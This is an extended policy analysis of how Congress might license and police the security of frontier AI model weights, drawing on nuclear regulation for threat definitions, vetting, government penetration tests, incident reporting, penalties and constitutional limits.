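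Spending is easier to audit, though it measures the company more than the model. A fixed dollar threshold also becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, although CSIS notes that the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. Michigan's pending bill is meant to address this by combining a low threshold for a single model, $5 million in computing, with a threshold of $100 million across all the developer's models in the previous 12 months.

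Revenue is the weakest of these tests for a security law. A start-up with billions in investment and no product could hold weights as dangerous as any other company's. The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this by applying its basic duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. A company might also split itself up to stay under a limit. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act*, the discussion draft that the bill grew from, defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, which would help a regulator count them together.

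Capability is what matters. The California Legislature acknowledges this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The bill's drafters considered having the attorney general propose ways of managing such models, though the legislature would still have had to pass another act to cover them. The final law left this proposal out.

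Testing mostly happens after training, which is too late to decide whether the building needed guards while the model was being trained. Results also depend on the testers' skill, and a model that fails a test may pass it three months later with better tools. If a dangerous result brought expensive duties, a developer would have reason to test less thoroughly.

These weaknesses suggest using the measures in sequence. Planned computing power, or spending, could decide who must apply for a license before training. The regulator would then assume that the new model needed the highest grade of protection until government tests supported a lower one. It could reduce the grade again once an equally capable model was free to download. The regulator would also need to move the thresholds both up and down. The FRONTIER Act apparently lets the government only raise its computing threshold, even though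 dangerous models will probably get cheaper to train.

### Choosing a regulator

The NRC couldn't simply extend its existing powers to AI. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed federal laws that the government might use against dangerous models and put the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising. It rated export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act higher. None of those was designed as a permanent licensing system for model weights, so Congress would have to choose an agency and give it the job.

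A new commission would be the closest copy of the NRC. Several commissioners with fixed terms can resist a sudden political demand better than one official can, and an agency that only regulates avoids the conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. But a new commission would take time to set up and staff, and its independence would be limited. The Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, and the NRC was already rewriting its security rules on a president's orders.

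The Commerce Department could start soonest. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law. The FRONTIER Act would also put its new office in Commerce. But the department exists largely to help American business, so it would have a conflict similar to the old commission's. Testing what a model can do is also quite different from judging whether a guard force or an isolated network can stop spies.

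The office would be weak under the bill. The secretary would appoint its head without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, the bill provides no money for it, and it couldn't issue subpoenas. Its head would find it hard to tell one of the country's most valuable companies that its security plan wasn't good enough.

The Energy Department knows the most about protecting things from foreign states. It guards nuclear weapons material, writes its own design basis threat and handles some of the government's most sensitive secrets. But it mostly controls the security of its own sites, through contractors it pays and can replace. Licensing private companies would be new to it. Its laboratories also do AI research, so developers might worry about showing it their methods.

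If speed matters most, the Commerce Department is probably the best choice, with a separate security office that has its own budget, inspectors and Senate-confirmed head. Congress could require the office to use a threat assessment from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. A single office should still make the licensing decision, because a developer facing two regulators could play them against each other, and the regulators could blame each other after a theft.

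The Center for American Progress objects to letting a president decide alone and in secret which models the public gets. It points out that an administration could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. The organization accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those safeguards would matter for security licenses too, because a regulator could delay a company it disliked by repeatedly finding fault with its security.

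### The standard, and whether cost counts

State laws hold a developer largely to its own framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. An earlier version of New York's act would have gone further by requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, which ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) noted with approval. Legislators later moved the act closer to California's law.

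"Reasonable" is a familiar legal standard, but it invites comparison with similar companies, so weak security can look reasonable if every developer has it. The NRC instead requires "adequate protection," which depends on the danger. That phrase has meaning for reactors only because of decades of rules, inspections and court cases, so the phrase alone would give an AI developer little guidance. An AI statute would have to order the regulator to define, by a set deadline, the attack that a licensee must defeat.

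The NRC can't consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. No AI developer can yet reliably stop attacks by the most capable states. If Congress copied the NRC's rule for AI and defined adequate protection as stopping those attacks, the regulator couldn't license the most dangerous models, however much developers spent on security. Some people would welcome that result, but Congress should choose it openly rather than cause it by accident when it copies the phrase "adequate protection" from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

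As a middle course, the regulator could require for the top grade the strongest protection that is technically achievable, regardless of price, and raise the requirement as the technology improves. It could then apply a cost-benefit test to anything extra.

Such a test would be unreliable. Suppose a theft would do $20 billion of harm in total, and a measure against it costs $300 million a year. If the measure cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $400 million a year and passes the test. If it cuts the chance only to 4 percent, it prevents $200 million and fails. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so the most important measures belong in the part of the standard where cost is not a factor.

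### Fees, state laws and firms already operating

The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would have very few companies to charge. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five, each with at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. If a regulator cost $200 million a year and those five paid for it equally, each would owe $40 million, or at most about 1.2 percent of its average yearly development spending. The companies could afford that, but the agency would lose a large share of its funding if one of them left the country or stopped training large models, so Congress would probably need to cover part of the budget.

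Developers usually want relief from state rules in return for federal ones. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It apparently doesn't tie that displacement to the federal duties, so states could still be barred from regulating those areas if a court struck down the duties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan to copy state laws into federal law and then override the states.

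ARI would allow preemption only for the specific job that Congress gives the federal regulator, and only if the federal law is strong and people keep their right to sue. That approach suits a security license. A developer can't easily follow two different approved plans for guarding the same building, so the federal plan should prevail there. But Congress can regulate how developers guard model weights without canceling state laws on child safety or employment. Meanwhile, states are trying other methods, such as Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

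A ban on unlicensed possession of covered weights would put every leading developer in violation on the day it took effect. The simplest solution is a provisional license for any company that registers promptly and submits a security plan by a fixed date, much as the NRC gave existing plants 180 days to submit cybersecurity plans. The regulator could order urgent measures in the meantime. Illinois is also phasing in its law, which takes effect in January 2027 but doesn't require audits until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

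A provisional license needs an expiry date. Without one, a company could keep training bigger models for years with only an unfinished plan, while a new competitor had to wait for full approval.

### Openly released weights

Once a company has published a model's weights and thousands of people have copies, a ban on unlicensed possession would be unenforceable and would make criminals of researchers and hobbyists. The statute would have to exempt weights that are already public, including those from foreign developers.

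The exemption creates a loophole. If guarding a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and publishing it costs nothing, a developer that can't afford to guard its model could escape the duty by giving the model away. A law meant to stop theft would then have led the developer to publish the model, leaving the public with no protection from its misuse.

The obvious fix is to require licensees to get permission before publishing covered weights. The regulator would test whether the model would let anyone do serious harm that they couldn't do with models already available. Most models would pass, and smaller ones would never need to apply. This requirement is harder to defend than the rest of a licensing law because it restricts voluntary publication, which raises constitutional questions that security rules do not. It would also deny outside researchers access to some of the best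 models, and a foreign company could publish a comparable model a few months later.

Congress could leave the publication of model weights unregulated and accept the loophole. Many developers would still keep their best models private, because they make money by selling access. But Congress would then be regulating only the developers that already wanted to protect their weights, and a company in financial trouble could escape regulation at any time by publishing its weights. Requiring permission to publish models in the top grade, and no others, seems the better choice, if the courts would allow it.

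### Audits and disclosure without a license

Many people who want stronger rules don't want licensing, and they have a decent case. There is no agreement yet on what adequate AI security is. A regulator that had to approve every plan in advance might write today's guesses into law, or delay developers while their foreign rivals kept working. With audits, developers can start work at once and try different defenses, while outsiders check which ones they use.

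Audit requirements can also become law. CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while lighter ones that followed the industry's own practices passed. Illinois now requires an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a requirement that California and New York dropped from their own bills. In September, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors. The FRONTIER Act would extend audits nationwide and have GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies.

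A legal duty to spend more on security would give companies less reason to fear antitrust suits than a voluntary agreement would. After several chief executives called for slower AI development in September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had coordinated in violation of antitrust law. Companies that agreed among themselves to spend more on security might worry about similar suits.

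Audits are limited by what somebody decides the auditor should check. An auditor who confirms that a company follows its own framework can give a good report to a company with a bad framework. Even the best outside assessments of AI companies make little use of confidential information. Auditors in older industries routinely see such information, and security is difficult to judge without it. ARI says a private market for this work doesn't exist yet, so the government would have to do the checking at first.

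Congress could solve much of this without a license by setting a mandatory security standard, sending government inspectors and imposing large fines. The fines would have to be much larger than those in Illinois, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent of the smallest annual revenue that triggers the audit, and far less than an isolated data center would cost.

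A license would add approval before the work starts, which matters more for theft than for most corporate failures. An auditor who finds in December that a model's weights were poorly guarded in March can recommend better security, but can't undo a theft by a foreign intelligence service in April. The argument for a license is strongest for the few models whose theft would be serious and permanent. Annual audits are probably enough for less capable models, whose theft would do limited harm.

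## Which security powers would Congress have to write into the law?

An AI licensing law could give its regulator broad power to make security rules, like the NRC's under section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act. But that power wouldn't let the regulator open FBI files, demand help from the intelligence agencies or punish someone for revealing how a company guards a building. It also wouldn't stop the regulator from quietly dropping a duty that developers disliked. Congress would have to cover these matters in the statute itself.

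The closest published proposal is SAFE-AI, one of several schemes that Mitch and colleagues designed. Developers of high-risk models would have to register them, submit a security plan for approval, and accept inspections and government hacking tests. Their security would have to protect against attacks by foreign states as well. SAFE-AI leaves detailed security controls for later.

| Clause | Nuclear model | Main change for AI | Basis for the change |
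|---|---|---|---|
| Threat definition | Section 170E and the public threat rule | Includes foreign intelligence services; has fixed review dates | Mitch and colleagues for state attackers; review dates inferred |
| Division of labor | Section 50.13 of the regulations | The government owes developers help | Nevo for the help; the legal duty inferred |
| FBI records | Section 149 | Covers anyone who can copy weights, on site or not | Inferred |
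| Appeals | Sections 149 and 73.56 | Review outside the company | Inferred |
| Protected security details | Section 147 | Covers how developers store weights | Inferred |
| Attack tests | Section 170D | Government attackers, four times a year | Nevo |
| Incident reports | NRC notification rules | One-hour deadline if weights may be leaving | Inferred |
| Emergency orders | Section 161 | Orders expire unless the regulator renews them | Inferred |
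| Inspection | Section 161 | Access to a full list of internal models | *Closing the AI Security Gap* for the list; access inferred |
| Penalties | Sections 186 and 234 | Fines that grow with the company; partial suspension | Inferred |

"Inferred" marks an extrapolation from nuclear law that goes beyond what the named proposals contain.

### A threat definition with a review date

Section 170E, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, required the NRC to revise the design basis threat once but set no date for the next revision. Lyman warns of the danger of leaving a threat definition unchanged for too long, saying that by September 2001 the NRC's requirements had fallen well behind the real threat. Al Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it partly because the plotters wrongly believed the airspace was defended.

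An AI statute should set a deadline for the first threat definition and require a review at least once a year, with a written decision even when nothing changes. Hacking changes quickly enough to justify yearly reviews. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A definition written in 2022 might have given developers weeks to install a patch.

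Some events should prompt an earlier review of the threat definition. *After Mythos*, a plan for frontier AI from the think tank IAPS, proposes that US intelligence officials develop measurable warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities and tie them to responses chosen in advance, such as stronger export controls. Congress could add a review of the threat definition to those responses.

Part of the definition would have to stay secret, as it does for reactors. The NRC treats its secret details as guidance, which would be a poor model for AI because a developer could do very little and still claim to meet a public rule as vague about hackers as the reactor rule. This suggests that Congress should make the secret part binding on the licensees that receive it. A binding secret rule needs some checks, so licensees should be able to comment on it in private, and judges and the responsible committees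 of Congress should be able to read it.

### Who deals with foreign states

An NRC regulation excused reactor owners from defending against enemy states, and people have argued about the meaning of "enemy" ever since. *H.R. 2708*, a bill in the 108th Congress (2003–2004) that never became law, would have written the owner's share of the defense into the Atomic Energy Act by defining the design basis threat as the enemy capability for which a facility is responsible. It would also have assigned federal security coordinators to the NRC's regional offices.

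Congress can't leave this to the regulator for AI, because foreign states are the thieves that matter most. Developers can't yet stop every state attack, but a blanket exclusion would let them ignore even routine spying. One possible division, inferred from nuclear practice and RAND's security levels, looks like this:

| Attack | Developer's duty | Government's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, disloyal employees, and routine operations by foreign intelligence services | Stop it alone | Share warnings |
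| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Slow it down, detect it, report it, and use the protections the government supplies | Supply intelligence, investigate key staff, share protective technology, and help remove the intruder |
| Attack by a foreign military | Make the weights unusable and get staff to safety | Defend the site |

The regulator should decide which duty applies based on the attacker's methods. The NRC took a similar approach in 2007, when it said that the threat reactor owners must defend against depends on what attackers can do. Otherwise a developer could blame every breach on a foreign state, and it might be months before anyone could prove or disprove the claim.

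The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies can't secure unreleased models alone and that the government must work with them. Nevo describes the help they need in more detail, including regular and emergency intelligence reports on plots against AI systems, faster clearances for key staff, and anti-tamper technology for computer hardware, some of which the government has been unwilling to share. He also proposes highly secure, government-owned data centers. Small pilot sites could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-sized sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.

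Nevo mostly recommends these as government programs. Congress would have to go further and require intelligence agencies by law to provide some of the help, because they have other priorities and good reasons to keep their best tools secret. Otherwise, a developer could be legally responsible for stopping an operation that only the government knew about.

If the government still fails to deliver, the regulator should not fine the developer, but it also should not let the developer keep the weights in a building that can't protect them. A developer isn't at fault for missing a warning it never received, but a theft would harm the public just as much whoever was at fault.

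### Vetting and the right to appeal

In section 149, Congress required fingerprint checks for anyone with unescorted access to a reactor. An AI version should cover anyone who can copy covered weights or weaken the protections around them, including cloud providers' technicians and engineers who log in from home. Without such a clause, developers would have to rely mainly on commercial background checks.

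The definition should also count AI agents. Otherwise, a developer could report that only 20 people can copy its weights when 500 agents can also copy them. The law could require a vetted person to approve each copy that an agent makes.

Two details of section 149 are worth keeping. It covers a company as soon as the company tells the NRC in writing that it intends to seek a license, so an AI developer under the same rule could check its staff before it started training a model. A company can also use the results of these checks only to decide on access, so it can't use an old conviction to decide whom to promote.

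An FBI check reveals little about someone who has lived mostly abroad, and nothing about a spy with a clean record. The government would have to do its own investigation of the few people with the most dangerous access. Section 145, which covers access to classified nuclear information, offers a precedent by allowing a majority of the commissioners to have the FBI investigate people in programs they certify as highly important or sensitive.

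Nevo wants two federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, to develop screening for AI staff that doesn't slow hiring too much. He thinks the screening may require exceptions to employment law, and he cites the NRC as a precedent. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving developers more access to the government's existing vetting programs, even if Congress passes no mandatory standards.

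Being refused access could harm an AI researcher more than it would an electrician at a nuclear plant. Only a few companies train frontier models, and if they shared refusals as reactor owners do, one mistaken refusal could end a researcher's career. Reactor workers can correct errors in their criminal records and have company managers review a refusal. That review would be useless if the refusal depended on intelligence the managers weren't allowed to see.

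These nuclear rules imply that the AI statute should let a worker who is refused access appeal to an independent panel that can see the secret evidence. The worker should get a summary of the reasons and a decision within a fixed time. Section 149 forbids a final refusal based solely on an arrest that ended in acquittal, and an AI law could similarly forbid one based solely on nationality or foreign relatives. The panel could still consider a foreign government's hold over the worker, such as threats to a parent.

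The panel should also check for retaliation. SAFE-AI would protect whistleblowers, but a manager who wanted to remove one could easily call them a security risk.

### Keeping security plans out of attackers' hands

Once developers submit their security plans, the regulator holds information that could help an attacker break into any of their facilities. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, the model for protecting such information, covers only nuclear material and facilities. Under Section 146, the commission can restrict information only where that act or another law gives it the power. Congress would probably have to give an AI regulator equally explicit power to protect the plans, because companies would otherwise have good reason to keep them vague.

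The protected category could include the developer's defenses and the details of failed tests. It shouldn't include what a model can do or the fact that a breach occurred, much as section 147 doesn't let the NRC conceal the routes of certain nuclear shipments.

A developer might label an embarrassing memo as protected to hide it. The law should therefore let employees show protected information to the regulator and Congress without penalty. Courts should be able to review the label, as they can under section 147.

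### Attack tests that the developer doesn't control

Section 170D left the NRC enough discretion to plan to let reactor owners run their own mock attacks. Congress could keep AI developers from testing their own security in this way by specifying in the statute who runs the tests.

Under Nevo's proposal, the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems. They would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings and deceive employees. Some tests would start with an insider's login to check whether the defenses could stop a rogue employee. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the methods of the most capable states.

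A surprise test would be easier to arrange at an AI developer than at a working reactor, because the testers could start hacking on any night with only a few people at the company aware of the test. They shouldn't take the real weights, so the regulator could place a decoy file of the same size on the system and fail the developer if the testers got it out.

Judging by the NRC's recent changes, the statute should also bar the developer from choosing the testers, writing the scenario or scoring the result. It should require the regulator to tell Congress every year how many tests developers failed. The NRC is about to stop reporting formal results for its exercises, and Congress could have prevented that by adding one sentence to section 170D.

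Congress would have to expressly authorize these tests, because federal law limits what the CIA and NSA can do inside the United States. A cloud provider would have to accept the tests as a condition of its building permit, with protection for its other customers' data. The testers should leave employees' homes and families alone, even though a real spy might target them. The agencies may hold back their best methods, since every test reveals something about those methods to the company. Passing would therefore be weaker evidence that the company could stop the most capable states than that it could stop criminals.

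### Incident reports and emergency orders

Reactor owners must notify the NRC of an incident within 1 to 24 hours, depending on how serious it is, according to *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. They must also report some events that harmed nobody. In 2024 one owner reported that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

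The same paper proposes that AI companies write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it poses no such threat. They would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. A security law could apply this test to claims in the developer's approved security plan, which would also cover unreleased models. For example, if one claim in the plan is that the computers holding the weights have no outside connection, and an engineer finds one, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had used it.

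The paper acknowledges that a company could file fewer reports by making fewer claims, and suggests letting the agency review the cases in advance. A licensing regulator would already have this power, since it could refuse to approve a vague plan.

A 24-hour reporting deadline is too long if someone may be copying the weights at that moment. At 100 megabytes per second, a 2-terabyte file could be copied in about five and a half hours. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would be much too long. A one-hour deadline for a suspected theft in progress, with 24 hours for everything else, would give the government a chance to help. The law should also copy section 190 of the Atomic Energy Act, so that nobody can use a prompt report against the developer in a lawsuit for damages.

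The duty to report breaches should cover more than access to model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A law that covered only weights would not require developers to report that kind of breach.

Reports are most useful if the regulator can act on them. The NRC did not issue new fire safety rules until 1980, five years after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. *AIs' threat to national security* proposes letting an agency investigate the cause of an AI incident and then order all the relevant companies to improve their security. An AI regulator could use this power to make every licensee disconnect a faulty product on the day one of them discovered the fault.

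A president might also be tempted to use an emergency order to hurt a company he or she dislikes. This risk suggests that each order should state its security reason, be open to quick court review, and expire after perhaps 90 days unless the regulator renews it or replaces it with a rule. The NRC's orders after September 11, 2001 stayed in force for years. An expiry date would have made the agency justify them again or write the general rules sooner.

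### Inspectors with enough staff

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. An AI regulator could do the same at each frontier developer, since there are so few of them. The inspectors would need clearances, access to records of who had copied what, and the right to enter rented data centers. They should also move to a different company every few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

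The statute should give inspectors a complete list of a developer's internal models, because they can't check the protection of a model they don't know about. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges developers to keep such an inventory, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. These versions may be more dangerous to lose than the model the company sells, but the company might never test them because it doesn't plan to release them.

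Congress can undermine an inspection power without repealing it. Mitch and colleagues report that the federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches rose sharply. In 2023 Congress let the authority for security rules at high-risk chemical plants expire, so CISA could no longer enforce them. An AI statute should therefore grant permanent authority and provide funding that doesn't depend entirely on a yearly vote.

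### Penalties that the regulator would use

SAFE-AI has a sensible sequence of penalties. A developer would start with a plan to correct the problem, then face rising fines and finally a suspension of its operations. The regulator could also publish violations. In the seven regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, agencies seldom punished anyone and mostly used the threat of penalties to get problems fixed.

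The fines need to grow with the company. The $100,000 a day in section 234 comes to $36.5 million over a year, about 1 percent of the average yearly development spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold. A developer might pay that to avoid months of delay. A fine set as a share of revenue or development spending would be harder to treat as a business expense.

Suspension may have the opposite problem of being too severe to use. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people and many hospitals rely on. The regulator should therefore be able to suspend only part of a license. It could stop new training, forbid further copies of the weights, or close one building while the developer kept serving customers from another.

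A company should have to guard its weights even while its license is fully suspended. Otherwise, a company that had lost its license, and with it most of its income, might stop paying its security staff. As a last resort, the regulator could take custody of the weights and move them to one of the secure government sites that Nevo proposes. Section 186, which lets the NRC enter a plant and run it in an emergency, is a rough precedent.

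### Drug tests and armed guards

Routine drug testing is one of the nuclear duties least suited to AI. An impaired reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, but an engineer who took drugs over the weekend is unlikely to lose a model's weights at work as a result. The main security worry is that someone might blackmail or bribe the engineer, and a urine test detects only one of the many things that could make an engineer vulnerable to that.

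A replacement should look for pressure on employees and make it easier for them to ask for help. Staff with sensitive access could report foreign contacts, serious money problems and unusual approaches from strangers. Nevo wants clear procedures for threatened employees to contact the government, and says that people who could single-handedly defeat a system's security may eventually need special protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests counseling and ethics advisers for staff in security work. An employee threatened by a spy is more likely to come forward if doing so won't automatically end their career.

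Fatigue limits might still make sense for the small teams that respond to alarms at night. Applying them to every programmer would achieve little.

Armed guards at a reactor must defeat attackers before they can cause a meltdown. Security at a data center would aim to keep intruders from leaving with a usable copy of the AI model. Encryption and hardware that erases its keys when someone opens the rack could do this without a gunfight, so ordinary guards would only need to delay the intruders and call the police. Some of this hardware isn't ready yet, so a site might need stronger guards until it is.

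Destroying the machines in a data center would be expensive for the developer but wouldn't normally endanger people nearby. But if a model were running a hospital network or a power grid, an attack on its data center could endanger the public. Protecting those services is a separate task from preventing theft.

### Detailed rules or required results

Mitch and colleagues found support for both detailed and performance-based rules. One security manager preferred the detailed rules for classified work because they were easier to understand and follow. Other experts found such rules too rigid, and one warned that companies treat them as boxes to check. Detailed rules also don't suit every site. A rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals would make little sense for a laboratory in the middle of an open university campus.

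Detailed rules go out of date, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's drug testing list shows. By 2012 the agency had received a petition to test for more synthetic drugs. It added several drugs in 2022, and in June 2026 it proposed to deny the petition, partly because the 2022 rule had dealt with some of it. In the meantime, plants could add locally common drugs to their own tests. A broader rule also requires them to immediately remove anyone who appears impaired, whatever the cause, so it still works when a new drug appears.

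But flexible rules can become outdated too. The chemical plant program had 18 broad performance standards, yet the government didn't update the accompanying cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Flexible rules also need skilled reviewers, because a company can choose weak measures and describe them persuasively.

For AI, the regulator should decide whether to require a result or prescribe a method based on whether anyone can observe a failure. A government team can test whether hackers can steal a decoy file, so the regulator can require developers to prevent such theft and let them choose how. But a test can't reveal whether a foreign intelligence service recruited an employee three years ago. To guard against that, the regulator needs some fixed rules, such as requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights and a permanent record that neither can change.

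Congress should list the results it wants in the statute and tell the regulator to keep a short set of compulsory measures, with regular reviews. The statute shouldn't name particular locks or software. The payment card industry's security standard has a useful exception that lets a company replace a required measure if it can show that the alternative meets the same goal.

### How the law would apply to one developer

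A hypothetical developer has 3,000 staff, 250 of whom can copy the weights of its best model. Another 40 can't copy the weights but can grant access, edit the records or change the software that protects the weights. The developer leases space in two data centers, where the operators employ 110 guards and technicians who can reach the machines.

The regulator would start by asking why 250 people need to copy the model. RAND found that most uses don't require free access to the full weights, so staff can usually work through an interface that runs the model without letting them take a copy. Suppose the developer moves 220 people to such an interface. It would then have five groups to vet:

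| Group | People | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Can copy the weights | 30 | Company vetting, FBI check and government investigation |
| Control access, records or protective software | 40 | Company vetting, FBI check and government investigation |
| Use the model through the restricted interface | 220 | Company vetting and FBI check |
| Data center guards and technicians | 110 | Building operator's vetting and FBI check |
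| Other staff | 2,710 | Ordinary hiring checks |

The government would investigate 70 people in total. If the developer had let all 250 people keep copying rights, the government would have had to investigate 290, and the developer might have waited much longer to start work. The developer therefore has a practical reason to limit access.

Government investigators want to deny access to one of the 70, a researcher, because of a secret report about a former colleague. She appeals, and the panel discovers that the report is about someone with a similar name, so she gets her access. Her own managers couldn't have found the mistake, because they weren't allowed to read the report.

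The developer holds the license, and each building's operator holds a permit. If a technician removes a drive from the southern site, the operator is responsible for having let the technician work unsupervised. If anyone can read the drive, the developer is responsible, because it controls the encryption. Neither company can transfer its duty to the other in the lease.

The developer must stop a criminal gang, a bribed engineer or an ordinary spying operation on its own, but it has no duty to shoot down a missile. If the NSA learns that a foreign service has spent years preparing to attack through a hidden flaw in a network device that both sites use, the government must warn the developer and help it replace the device. The developer must do the work, watch for intruders and report any sign of them within an hour.

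In March, government testers attack the southern site without warning, using a maintenance account that belongs to the building's operator. The developer's approved plan limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, but someone has set the limit to 50. The testers copy the 2-terabyte decoy in 11 hours instead of 23 days. An alarm sounds after four hours, but the person on duty assumes the transfer is a routine backup.

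The same day, the regulator issues an emergency order that freezes all copying at the southern site and requires every other licensee that rents from the same operator to check its maintenance accounts. The regulator fines the developer and the operator and gives each 30 days to correct its own mistakes. The public learns that the developer failed a test, but the details stay protected.

The testers return in May and succeed again, because the new alarm procedure works only on weekdays. The regulator suspends the southern site's permit. The developer erases its copies there and serves customers more slowly from the northern site. It also has to stop training its next model, which needed both sites.

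If the northern site also failed, the regulator could suspend the whole license. The developer would then have to stop serving customers until it passed a new test. It would still have to pay its security staff and guard the weights, or else hand the weights over to the government.

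## Would an AI licensing law survive in court?

A law that only required frontier developers to guard their model weights would probably survive in court. Surprise inspections, large fines and license suspensions should also be defensible if Congress drafts the provisions carefully. A requirement to get permission before publishing weights would be much more vulnerable. No court has ruled on a law like this, so these predictions rest on how judges have treated software, nuclear plants and other regulated businesses.

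### Are model weights speech?

A developer could argue that a model is an expressive work, so requiring a license to train one is like requiring a license to own a printing press. The First Amendment would make such a requirement very hard to defend.

Courts have given computer code some protection as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A district court and then a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that his source code was speech, but the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit also treated code as speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

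Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses individually, and they instruct a machine rather than a person. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they believe the Ninth Circuit left unprotected in Bernstein's case.

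Their conclusion is plausible but uncertain. In *Corley* the court said a program doesn't lose protection just because a computer carries out its instructions. Developers also choose the data and values that shape a model, and much of what it produces is text. Mark and Scher themselves advise lawmakers to assume that AI models will get strong protection.

A duty to guard weights should survive even on that assumption. It doesn't prevent a company from expressing any view, and it mostly concerns files the company wants to keep secret anyway. A court would probably call the duty content-neutral, meaning it applies whatever message the model conveys. The government would then have to show that the duty substantially served an important interest. Keeping a dangerous model away from foreign spies should qualify, since courts have accepted much smaller interests, such as saving energy.

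The best precedent for developers challenging the law may be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). The Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, because a government could use such a tax to punish the press. An AI security license would also single out a few companies, but it would do so because their models would be the most dangerous if stolen. Minnesota had no comparable reason, since it could have raised the money by taxing businesses generally. The security reason would become hard to believe if the regulator started using the license to influence models' output.

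### Permission to publish

A company that needs permission to publish its weights faces a prior restraint, which is a limit on speech before it happens. Courts dislike these limits. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government couldn't stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, courts consider whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

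In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge found that a magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb met this test. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for such a ban based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

A licensing system has a better chance than a flat ban. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for:

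- clear standards for approval
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A regulator that could leave an application unanswered for two years would fail on the second, however dangerous the model.

The regulator would also have to test what the model can tell people, such as how to make a biological weapon. A court might decide that this makes the rule content-based, in which case the government would need a compelling interest and a rule that restricted little more speech than necessary. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that AI-assisted biological weapons would fit that precedent, but that some judges might find the danger of losing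 control of an AI system too abstract.

The government's case would be weakest if anyone could already download an equally dangerous foreign model, because refusing permission would then achieve little. A test that counts only the harm a model adds beyond what is already available would therefore be fairer and easier to defend. Congress should also put the publication rule in its own section and state that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes that section down.

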